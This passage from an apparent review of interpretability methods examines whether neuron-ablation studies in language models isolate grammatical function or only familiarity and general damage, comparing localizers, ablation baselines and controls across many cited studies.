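When the researchers removed 5% of the neurons, removing random ones did 84% as much damage as removing the chosen ones. When they instead replaced 1% with an average value, random neurons accounted for 74% as much damage. Targeting the chosen neurons did more damage in all four versions of the experiment, so they seem to matter more for grammar than random neurons. But in two of the four versions, most of the loss could be general damage.

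Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistently the same neurons were selected, measured by the overlap of the two halves, and how much those neurons mattered, measured by the loss of accuracy (correlation 0.16, p = 0.18). A neuron can respond reliably to a grammatical error even if the model hardly uses it to choose between sentences.

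### What shuffled labels rule out

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also addressed the outlier objection. They took only the 1,000 grammatical sentences for each phenomenon, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the selection on two halves of the data. If the method picked certain neurons because of their large or variable values, it should have picked the same ones in both halves. The overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly what would be expected by chance.

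This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which outliers are selected whatever the contrast, but not the version in the invented example. An outlier that averages 60 for grammatical sentences and 57 for ungrammatical ones has a high t in both halves when the labels are real. With shuffled labels, both groups average about 60, so the outlier is no longer selected. The table compares what the explanations predict.

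| Why the method selects a neuron | Overlap with real labels | Overlap with shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It responds to grammatical structure | high | about 1% |
| It responds to sequence-level familiarity | high | about 1% |
| It is an outlier that shifts slightly with errors | high | about 1% |
| It is an outlier, and size alone is enough | high | high |
| Observed | 63% to 95% | 1.03% |

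The control can't test familiarity, because both of its groups consist of grammatical sentences. Random labels spread common and rare sentences evenly between the groups, so a neuron that tracks familiarity would separate them no better than chance, just like a structural neuron. A test of familiarity would need groups that differ in it, such as common grammatical sentences in one and rare grammatical sentences in the other.

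Kryvosheieva and colleagues also say the control excludes effects of BLiMP's templates, the sentence patterns a program used to generate the pairs. It does exclude regularities that grammatical sentences share with one another. But a template can also put every error in the same place, as the swapped final words did in the study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. The control does not exclude this cue, because the cue separates the real groups and disappears when the labels are random.

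Comparing neurons chosen from different collections of sentences offers some protection against template cues. Neurons chosen with BLiMP overlapped more than expected by chance (p = 0.03) with neurons chosen from three other sets of minimal pairs, which differ in sentence length and in how they were built. One of these sets, by Gulordava and colleagues, also includes nonsense sentences made from real words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues left out these nonsense sentences, which could have shown whether the same neurons respond when the word combinations are unfamiliar.

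### Do agreement neurons track grammar or word combinations?

The main finding is that different types of agreement shared more neurons with each other than with other grammatical phenomena. Agreement is the matching of word forms within a sentence. BLiMP tests it between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a word such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to.

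| Neurons for an agreement phenomenon compared with neurons for | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Another phenomenon with the same type of agreement | 23% to 69% |
| A different type of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Replacing a word with another of similar frequency | 13% |
| Grammar other than agreement | 6% to 8% |
| Chance | 1% |

The most informative overlap is between two determiner–noun phenomena that shared 86% of their neurons. The error comes from changing the noun in one, as in "this chapters", and the determiner in the other, as in "these chapter". A neuron that only detected a particular word ending should not have scored highly on both. The neurons seem to respond to the mismatch between the two words. But a mismatch is also a rare combination of neighbouring words, so the neurons could still be responding to an unfamiliar sequence.

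The low overlap with other grammar helps to narrow that explanation down. Some pairs of phenomena shared almost no neurons, which is evidence against a single, general signal for how probable a sentence is. The ungrammatical sentence is the less probable one in most BLiMP pairs, so neurons carrying such a signal should have been selected for most of the 67 phenomena. One neuron in Gemma was selected for 52 phenomena and might carry a general signal of this kind, or it might be an outlier, but no other neuron in any model was shared as widely.

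The results for Russian support the same conclusion. In Gemma, the neurons for Russian agreement overlapped 9% to 11% with those for English agreement, but only 5% to 6% with those for other English grammar. The two languages use different alphabets, so shared tokens can't explain the extra overlap, and a general response to improbable text should have produced about the same overlap with both kinds of English grammar. In Chinese, only the neurons for agreement between nouns and classifiers (words used when counting) overlapped clearly more with English agreement than with other English grammar. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more neurons for subject–verb agreement (correlation 0.46).

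A more specific kind of sequence-level familiarity could still be the explanation. A model might have many neurons that each respond to particular rare combinations, such as "these" before a noun without "s". Different types of agreement would share some of these neurons, because English marks number with the same few endings, whereas a misplaced question word would involve others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that agreement relied mainly on neurons in the MLPs, while grammar that links distant words relied more on attention. They suggest that MLPs handle local relations. These are also the easiest relations to capture from how often words appear next to each other.

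Kryvosheieva and colleagues come closest to testing this with their word-swap control, BLiMP-Lex. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical BLiMP sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical. They then selected neurons using the contrast between the original and altered sentences. These neurons overlapped with agreement neurons by 13.33% on average. The researchers point out that this is lower than the overlap between different types of agreement, and conclude that agreement neurons mainly capture syntactic distinctions.

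The figure is also higher than the overlap with other grammar. This is harder to explain if agreement neurons respond only to structure. Both sentences in a BLiMP-Lex pair are grammatical and have the same structure, so a purely structural neuron should appear on the list only by chance, about 1% of the time. An overlap 13 times as high suggests some agreement neurons also respond to the words themselves, their meanings, or how well they go together.

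BLiMP-Lex cannot separate these possibilities. The program drew each new word at random, without regard to meaning, so the altered sentence is often a less familiar combination of words as well as a less sensible one. The frequency match is also loose, allowing a replacement up to about ten times as common or as rare as the original. Because rare words greatly outnumber common ones, a random draw within that range will more often produce a rarer word, so the comparison probably still includes some difference in how familiar the individual words are.

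Still, most agreement neurons were not on the BLiMP-Lex list, which is good evidence that word swaps and agreement errors affect partly different neurons, although a neuron just outside the top 1% may respond strongly to word swaps. The lists also don't show which neurons caused the drop in accuracy. The shared 13% could account for little or most of it, and the published ablations don't separate them from the rest.

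### Does a high score mean a neuron matters?

A localizer ranks neurons by how differently they respond to two sets of input, which may not match how much the model depends on them. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested this outside grammar, with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find mathematics neurons, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find neurons for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Then they set the top-ranked 1% of neurons, the bottom-ranked 1% or a random 1% to zero.

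Removing the top neurons didn't lower performance on the matching tasks significantly more than removing the others did. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, removing the bottom neurons lowered performance significantly more than removing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the top mathematics neurons lowered performance more than removing the top theory-of-mind neurons.

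Jamaa and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest t as their bottom neurons but describe them as the least active, which makes the result on MATH seem more surprising than it is. A strongly negative t means that a neuron responds more to the control condition. A neuron with a t of −12 on the mathematics contrast is more active for easy sums than for hard ones, so it could easily matter for mathematics. A neuron that responded equally to both would have a t near zero and rank near the middle. The result is still a problem for the localizer, because a high score didn't identify the neurons that mattered most.

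AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier got mixed results with these two localizers, but removing the neurons selected by the language localizer did far more damage than removing random ones in every model. One reason may be that sentences and non-word lists differ in so many ways. A broad contrast can select neurons that almost every task needs, so the large effect of removing them is weak evidence of what they do. The narrower contrasts in the later study selected neurons that often mattered no more than random ones.

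Wu and colleagues changed the ranking method while keeping the question the same. They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models, removed them, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text in the two languages. First they ranked neurons by multiplying each neuron's value by its gradient, which roughly estimates how much the model's prediction error would change if the neuron were zero. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt prediction of Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt prediction of English significantly more than Chinese in only 5.

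Next they ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the languages, as a localizer does. Of the nine models they tested this way, seven showed a significant selective effect for Chinese and seven for English. Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry flipped, but judging by the number of significant results, it disappeared. Either way, a conclusion about how models separate two languages depended on how the researchers scored neurons.

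The ranking method matters when comparing the grammar studies. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked neurons with a gradient, whereas AlKhamissi and Kryvosheieva and their colleagues ranked them by activity. If their results differ, the cause may be the contrast, the ranking method or both. One half of the double dissociation between Chinese and English depended on the ranking method, so the missing half of the double dissociation between H and L might too.

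### Choosing and testing on the same data

Selecting the highest-scoring of many neurons also exaggerates how strongly they respond. Suppose none of the 131,072 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B responded to a contrast, and their t-scores were only noise. The top 1% would still have scores above about 2.3, and the highest would probably be above 4. On new data, the average score of that 1% would fall to zero.

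Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons that respond to a particular concept, such as Paris. They used d′, the distance in standard deviations between a neuron's average values for two kinds of text. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on held-out data. A d′ of 2 is still a clear difference, but for several concepts the held-out d′ was lower than the d′ for made-up concepts with no real content.

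The simplest protection is to choose neurons with some of the data and test them with the rest, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) does this for localizers for social reasoning in 20 models. It selects neurons with 90% of the stimuli, checks whether they still respond differently on the remaining 10%, and repeats this ten times with different splits.

Held-out data protect against neurons that scored well by luck, but not against those that respond to a cue found throughout the dataset. For example, a neuron that responds to the final article in the unacceptable hierarchical sentences of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues would score just as well on the held-out half.

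## What should the damage from switching neurons off be compared with?

A researcher who has chosen neurons well still has to decide what value to put in their place and what to compare the damage with. If removing 1,000 grammar neurons lowers a model's accuracy by ten points, some of the loss may come from the replacement value, and some might have occurred whichever 1,000 neurons the researcher removed.

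### What replaces the neuron's value

Let z(x) be a neuron's value when the model reads input x. Most studies use one of three replacements:

- Zero ablation: z(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: z(x) → (1/n) Σ z(xᵢ), the average over n reference inputs
- Patching: z(x) → z(x′), the neuron's value on another input x′

Patching with a randomly drawn x′ is also called resample ablation. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that zero, mean and resample ablation leave the neuron with no information about x. Patching from a minimal-pair partner leaves some information, because the two sentences share most of their words. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues patched from the partner to rank their neurons and used mean ablation to switch them off.

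In an invented example, a neuron's value stays within 0.2 of 5. It is 5.2 on a grammatical sentence and 4.8 on an ungrammatical one. Later layers add half of this value to the margin, which is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The rest of the network contributes −2.0 to the margin for the grammatical sentence and −3.0 for the ungrammatical one. The model answers "Yes" when the margin is positive.

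| Neuron's value | Margin, grammatical sentence | Margin, ungrammatical sentence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own (5.2 or 4.8) | +0.6 | −0.6 | 100% |
| Mean (5.0) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Patched from the partner (4.8 or 5.2) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 100% |
| Zero | −2.0 | −3.0 | 50% |

Mean and zero ablation remove the same information, since both fix the neuron at one value for every sentence. Losing that information moves each margin by 0.1, which changes no answers. Zeroing the neuron makes the model output "No" every time, because the later layers depend on a steady contribution of about 2.5. The harm comes from the off-distribution activation, since zero is 25 times further from 5 than the neuron's normal activations are.

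Most neurons are probably not like this one. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most neurons in the attention layers they examined have values spread evenly around zero, with a minority centred elsewhere. For most neurons, replacing a value with zero is therefore nearly the same as replacing it with the mean. When the team replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with the mean and 48% with zero, but to between 18% and 27% with values recorded on random characters, random tokens or generated text. Replacing a neuron's value with one it produces on other input can evidently do more harm than replacing it with a constant.

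### Missing information and false information

The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal (2021) with showing that ablation can put a model into states outside its training distribution. Chan and colleagues (2022) instead took replacement values from other inputs, chosen because they should be interchangeable if a hypothesis about the model is right.

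Li and Janson explain why real values can still do damage. Ablation deletes information, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a researcher might give one neuron the value it has for plural subjects while every other neuron indicates a singular subject. The value is normal for that neuron, but the combination may never have occurred in training.

Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least:

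a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, z = a), M(x))]

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, z = a) is its prediction with the neuron fixed at a, and L measures how much the two differ. No constant contains information about x, so any extra harm from using a constant other than a* must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So even with mean ablation, about two-thirds of the measured damage was avoidable. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a single neuron can probably insert less false information than a block.

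An activation's distance from the normal range doesn't show whether the departure matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds on work by Grant and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of large departure. Harmless ones have no effect on later layers, while "pernicious" ones produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

Ablation can also affect familiar and unfamiliar input differently even if the neurons do the same job for both. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the effects of ablating attention on the two kinds of data were only weakly correlated (0.24). The paper suggests that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. If so, removing a set of neurons could do more harm on Jabberwocky than on English because the backups fail,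 and the difference would be weak evidence of what the removed neurons respond to.

### Random neurons

The least strict comparison set contains the same number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model. A stricter one draws the same number from each layer, as in the H and L experiment.

A study of parts of speech shows how impressive a result can look when compared with a layer-matched random set of neurons. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences in which the next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They shortlisted the neurons, here numbers inside the MLPs, that most often contributed strongly to the predicted word, then kept those whose involvement varied significantly between the four word classes. They disabled the remaining 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total, and counted how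 often the predicted word changed class.

| Original word class | Changed, random neurons disabled | Changed, selected neurons disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective | 4.1% | 59.2% |
| Verb | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverb | 0.85% | 37% |
| Noun | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| Average | 3.6% | 41.2% |

The random baseline shows that removing just any 1.1% of neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, would not have had this effect, but removing other influential neurons might have. The researchers first selected neurons for their influence on the output, and about four-fifths of that shortlist then passed the test for word class. General damage to the model could also produce a high score. If the damaged model predicted "the" after every sentence, the word class would change in 100% of cases, because "the" belongs to none of the four classes.

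The selected neurons contain information about word class. In new sentences, the pattern of which ones contributed most predicted the next word's class with an average accuracy of 84% across the layers. But disabling the neurons for all four classes together can't show whether the noun neurons matter more for nouns than for verbs. The roughly 1,400 shortlisted neurons that failed the word-class test would have been a stricter comparison, because they were also influential but had no clear preference for a class.

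### Disturbances of equal size

A researcher can allow for outlier neurons by matching each selected neuron with one from the same layer whose value is usually as large, or by comparing disturbances of equal size.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared the damage from ablating a block in image-recognition models with the damage from another change of the same size. Replacing a block's output with its mean changes each number in the output vector by some amount, and for the comparison they applied the same changes in shuffled order. If the real change was (3, −1, 0, 2), the shuffled one might be (0, 2, 3, −1). Both vectors have length √14 and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

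In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In another model, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect lost content when that content matters.

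MambaVision's blocks did contribute, though. Removing all the blocks of one type caused between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately, and far more damage than shuffled changes to the same blocks. The remaining blocks had apparently compensated when only one was missing. A component may therefore contribute even if removing it alone does no more damage than the control.

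For grammar neurons, a researcher could record how much ablating H changes each value and apply those changes to other neurons in the same layer. When there are outliers, shuffling the changes this way can apply a change of 60 to a neuron whose value rarely exceeds 1. Kousar and Zia's second control keeps each change on its original neuron and reverses the sign of randomly chosen ones. It handles outliers better but is a weaker comparison, because about half the changes stay the same. Sankaranarayanan, AlKhamissi, Kryvosheieva and their colleagues used neither control.

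### Sets that do equal overall harm

The strictest of these comparisons requires the second set to damage the model as much overall as the first. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, measured overall damage by perplexity, which increases as a model becomes worse at predicting text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. If the tokens of a two-token text got probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

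Kong and colleagues also studied neurons inside the MLPs, but they used each neuron's value, a, before it passes through the activation function SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)). Older networks often used a function that turns every negative value into 0, whereas SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative values, such as −0.27 when a is −1. Kong and colleagues removed only these negative outputs, by replacing a with max(a, 0). Because SiLU's output is never below about −0.28, this changes a neuron's output much less than zeroing a neuron whose value is near 5.

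They chose neurons by how their values were distributed. For each neuron, they recorded its values on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated the Wasserstein distance from a bell curve. Roughly, this is how far the values would have to move, on average, to form a bell curve. Neurons with a high distance also tend to give very different values for similar inputs. They didn't use any grammatical contrast to select neurons, so a selective effect on grammar can't simply result from choosing neurons for grammar.

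Kong and colleagues ablated the 1% of neurons with the highest distance in each layer. For the comparison set, they started with the lowest-ranked neurons and added more until perplexity rose by as much. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen3 8B, 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B.

They tested grammar on BLiMP and on TSE, which has about 350,000 minimal pairs covering agreement, words like "themselves", and words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context. In both tests, the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The last row for each model shows the average of its published scores on eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

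| Model and test | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Perplexity-matched set | Random 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
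| Qwen3, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3, other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the result is a double dissociation. Switching off the top 1% of neurons harmed grammar more, while switching off the matched set harmed the other abilities more and even raised accuracy on TSE. A difference in total damage can't explain this, because which set did more harm depended on the test. Neither half of the experiment on H and L controlled for overall damage in this way.

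The selectivity was much weaker in Qwen3. Switching off the top 1% still harmed grammar more than switching off the matched set, but it also did slightly more harm on average to the other abilities, and did more harm on four of the eight tests. So Qwen3 shows only the grammar half of the dissociation. The effect also depends heavily on the grammar test. Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance on TSE but lost only 3.7 and 5.4 points on BLiMP, although BLiMP covers a much wider range of grammar.

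Two sets of neurons matched on perplexity do the same average harm when switched off, but they can harm different tokens. Suppose half the tokens in a text are grammatical words and half are content words. Switching off set A raises −ln p by 0.4 for every grammatical word, where p is the probability the model gives that word, and switching off set B does the same for every content word. Both raise the average by 0.2 and so multiply perplexity by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Yet switching off set A would probably do more harm on tests of grammatical agreement, and switching off set B would probably do more on science questions.

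In Llama, ablating the top 1% of neurons harmed the prediction of determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles more than ablating the matched set did, but this was not true for nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Kong and colleagues interpret this as damage to syntax. But the affected classes also contain some of the most common tokens in English, so the neurons may process very common words without tracking the structure around them. The matched set controls for general damage much better than random neurons do, but it doesn't rule out an effect of word-level familiarity. Testing both sets on rare grammatical constructions or nonsense sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.

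Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs without changing their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than setting the negative values to zero did. They conclude that the sign contains essential information. The result also fits Li and Janson's account of spoofing, since reversing a signal replaces it with false information instead of just removing it. The increase in perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how much the model normally depends on the signal.

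### Does ablation spare grammatical sentences?

Another approach compares the effects of one ablation on two kinds of sentence. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that become active when a sentence breaks a rule. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In six models, they set to zero the features that were more active on ungrammatical BLiMP sentences than on grammatical ones.

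If these features lower the probability of bad sentences, removing them should raise it. Hardy and Padó required three results in the same layer, using an equal number of random features as the baseline for each. The table counts how often each result occurred across 78 cases (13 areas of grammar in each of six models).

| Criterion | Met | Met with statistical significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ungrammatical sentences become more probable than with random features removed | 61 | 59 |
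| Grammatical sentences barely change (by less than 0.05 in average log-probability, and no differently from the random control) | 19 | 12 |
| Ungrammatical sentences are affected more than grammatical ones | 30 | 15 |
| All three together | 4 | 1 |

The one significant case was in GPT-2. Most ablations that made bad sentences more probable also changed the probability of good ones, and Hardy and Padó conclude that the features often encode general fluency. If they had checked only the first criterion, they would have found apparent detectors of grammatical errors in more than three-quarters of cases.

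The third criterion is stricter than its description, which requires only a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences. The published formula requires the difference between the two log-probabilities *after* ablation to be positive, so the model must end up preferring ungrammatical sentences on average. For determiner-noun agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by only 0.046, but the case still failed because the grammatical sentences remained more probable. Some of the failures on this criterion therefore come from the formula, although the second criterion is unaffected and was met even less often.

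The second criterion also suits only one kind of structural sensitivity. An error detector that is inactive on good sentences should pass it, but a neuron that is highly active when phrases are complete would fail even though it tracks structure, because removing it affects good sentences most. The negative result is therefore evidence against dedicated error detectors, but much weaker evidence against structural neurons in general.

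### Neurons that regulate confidence

Ablation can also change a model's answers by changing its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of neuron in the last layer that regulate confidence.

Entropy neurons lengthen the final activation vector in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The network then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks the parts that do determine the logits. This makes the model less certain but hardly changes its ranking of the possible next tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the grammar study.

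A change in confidence shouldn't affect whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable, but it can reverse a comparison of whole sentences. In a language with only two tokens, suppose an intact model gives the two tokens of a good sentence probabilities of 0.75 and 0.366, and those of a bad sentence 0.5 and 0.5. The good sentence is more probable, at about 0.27 against 0.25. If removing an entropy neuron doubles every logit, the good sentence's token probabilities become 0.9 and 0.25, while the bad sentence's stay at 0.5. The bad sentence is now more probable, at 0.25 against 0.225, although the ranking of the tokens at each position hasn't changed.

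Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in training text. They matter most for unfamiliar input because a model's predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies when it is less certain, as Stolfo and colleagues found in Pythia 410M.

Neurons like these could produce a selective loss on nonsense sentences. Suppose removing one raises "No" by 0.2 relative to "Yes". For "a woman reads a chapter", "Yes" was ahead by 1.5, so the answer stays the same. For "a wug ungos the snorfle", "Yes" was ahead by only 0.1, so the answer changes to "No". Accuracy falls on Jabberwocky but not on English, even though the neuron carries no information about grammar. Reporting the margins as well as the accuracy would reveal this if the shift is the same for acceptable and unacceptable sentences, because the difference between their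 margins would not change.

The prompts in the grammar study might involve such neurons especially often, because ten worked examples in the same format make a prompt highly repetitive. In GPT-2 Small, removing the influence of one entropy neuron during repeated text lowered the uncertainty of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Nobody has checked how many of the H or L neurons regulate confidence.

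### When random damage produces the right pattern

General damage might seem less likely to produce a distinctive pattern of errors than a simple fall in accuracy. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, and asked it to name pictures. They compared its errors with those of 278 people with aphasia (impaired language) after a stroke. The errors included related words, such as "moth" for "butterfly", and invented words.

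They added random noise to the weights connected to a chosen share of the 5,120 units in one layer, rather than ablating neurons. They varied the layer, the share and the amount of noise across 4,000 combinations. A match required at least six of the seven types of response to be about as frequent in the model as in the patient.

The damaged model matched 59.4% of patients when the units were chosen at random, and 58.3% when the same number were chosen by a localizer because they responded most differently during picture naming. Yang and colleagues conclude that the matches depend on the layer, the share of units damaged and the noise, not on which units are damaged. A realistic error pattern is therefore not evidence that the damaged units specialise in naming.

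The comparison was too weak to show that the choice of units *never* matters. The damaged share ranged from 10% to 100% of a layer. At 60%, a random set contains about 60% of the selected units, and at 100% the two sets are identical. Yang and colleagues also compared only overall matching rates, after searching thousands of combinations for each patient. A stricter test would damage a small share of units, fix the layer and the noise in advance, and compare the errors patient by patient.

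## Can behaviour be attributed to individual neurons at all?

A good baseline shows whether one set of neurons matters more than another, but not whether a single neuron has a function of its own. We assume it has one when we ask whether it responds to structure or to familiarity.

### One neuron can serve several functions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checks a description of a GPT-2 XL neuron as a detector of days of the week. The neuron responded in a sentence about a music class on Wednesdays, but also in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

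One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly observed polysemantic neurons, but that superposition is still only a hypothesis about why they exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that features can also share neurons when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

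Suppose that s is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, that f is 1 for a familiar sentence and 0 for an unfamiliar one, and that two neurons combine them:

Neuron 1 = 0.8s + 0.6f

Neuron 2 = −0.6s + 0.8f

Neuron 1 tracks both structure and familiarity, but later layers can still recover s exactly by calculating 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2. If a researcher fixes neuron 1 at its average, the same calculation gives 0.36s − 0.48f plus a constant. The model's estimate of grammaticality then depends more on familiarity than on grammar, although familiarity had no influence on it before the ablation.

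A neuron can also respond to a combination of properties, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls mixed selectivity. For example, its value might be high only when a sentence is both grammatical and made of common words. Removing it would harm the model's judgements of English sentences but not of Jabberwocky ones, so it would look like a familiarity neuron even though it also depends on structure.

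Neurons in an MLP's output vector are probably mixed more often than neurons inside the MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With a standard ranking method, they needed about 100 times as many neurons from the output vectors as from inside the MLPs. They suggest this is because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its internal numbers separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Nothing similar happens to the output vectors. Sankaranarayanan, AlKhamissi, Kryvosheieva and their colleagues all took their neurons from output vectors.

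### One function can involve many neurons

Removing a neuron may change nothing because other neurons carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example from a language model with specially designed MLPs. Switching off a unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed the log-probability of next-token predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends instead removing a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons like the one that recovers s above.

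The effects of different neurons can also cancel. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes scoring groups of neurons for their importance to reasoning, separately on each half of the data. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100, while rankings of single neurons were noise. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much more agreement between halves, but they ranked neurons by their response to errors, not by their effect on the answer.

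Ranking neurons one at a time also favours whichever function is concentrated in fewer neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons track structure, each with an effect of 0.001, and 500 neurons track familiarity, each with an effect of 0.01. If effects add up, structure contributes 10 in total and familiarity 5. But the top 1,000 neurons would include all 500 familiarity neurons, with a total effect of 5, and only 500 structure neurons, with a total effect of 0.5. Ablating these 1,000 neurons would make familiarity look ten times as important as structure, even though its total effect across all neurons is half as large.

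### The rest of the model may compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a model that was recalling facts, another attention layer contributed more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads in several models processing ordinary text. The compensation was partial, and its size varied from head to head.

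Some apparent compensation may not be a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) refers in its subtitle to "counterweights and the semblance of self-repair". Suppose that component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and component B always subtracts a third of what A adds, leaving 2. Removing A leaves B with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. B seems to have repaired a third of the damage, but its calculation hasn't changed.

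When parts of a model are removed, other parts don't always compensate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the parts that four models relied on for the concept of animacy, then searching for a backup. The search found almost nothing in any of the models, though it could have missed a backup spread over a large part of the network.

Small drops in performance are hard to interpret. For example, removing the L set did not harm judgements about position rules significantly more than removing the H set did. The L neurons may have no special importance for those rules, or the rest of the model may have compensated for their removal.

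### Needed is not the same as sufficient

Even a large drop in performance after zeroing a neuron shows at most that the model needs that neuron. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B using two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed these neurons even though they carried no detectable information about the city in question.

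Grammar neurons could pass the usual tests in the same way in studies that replace their values with zero, but probably not in the study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, which replaced them with averages.

Different sets of neurons can also each be enough to change the same answer. In a second experiment on three small models, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Patching 12 neurons with values from the first step alone ("France") often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

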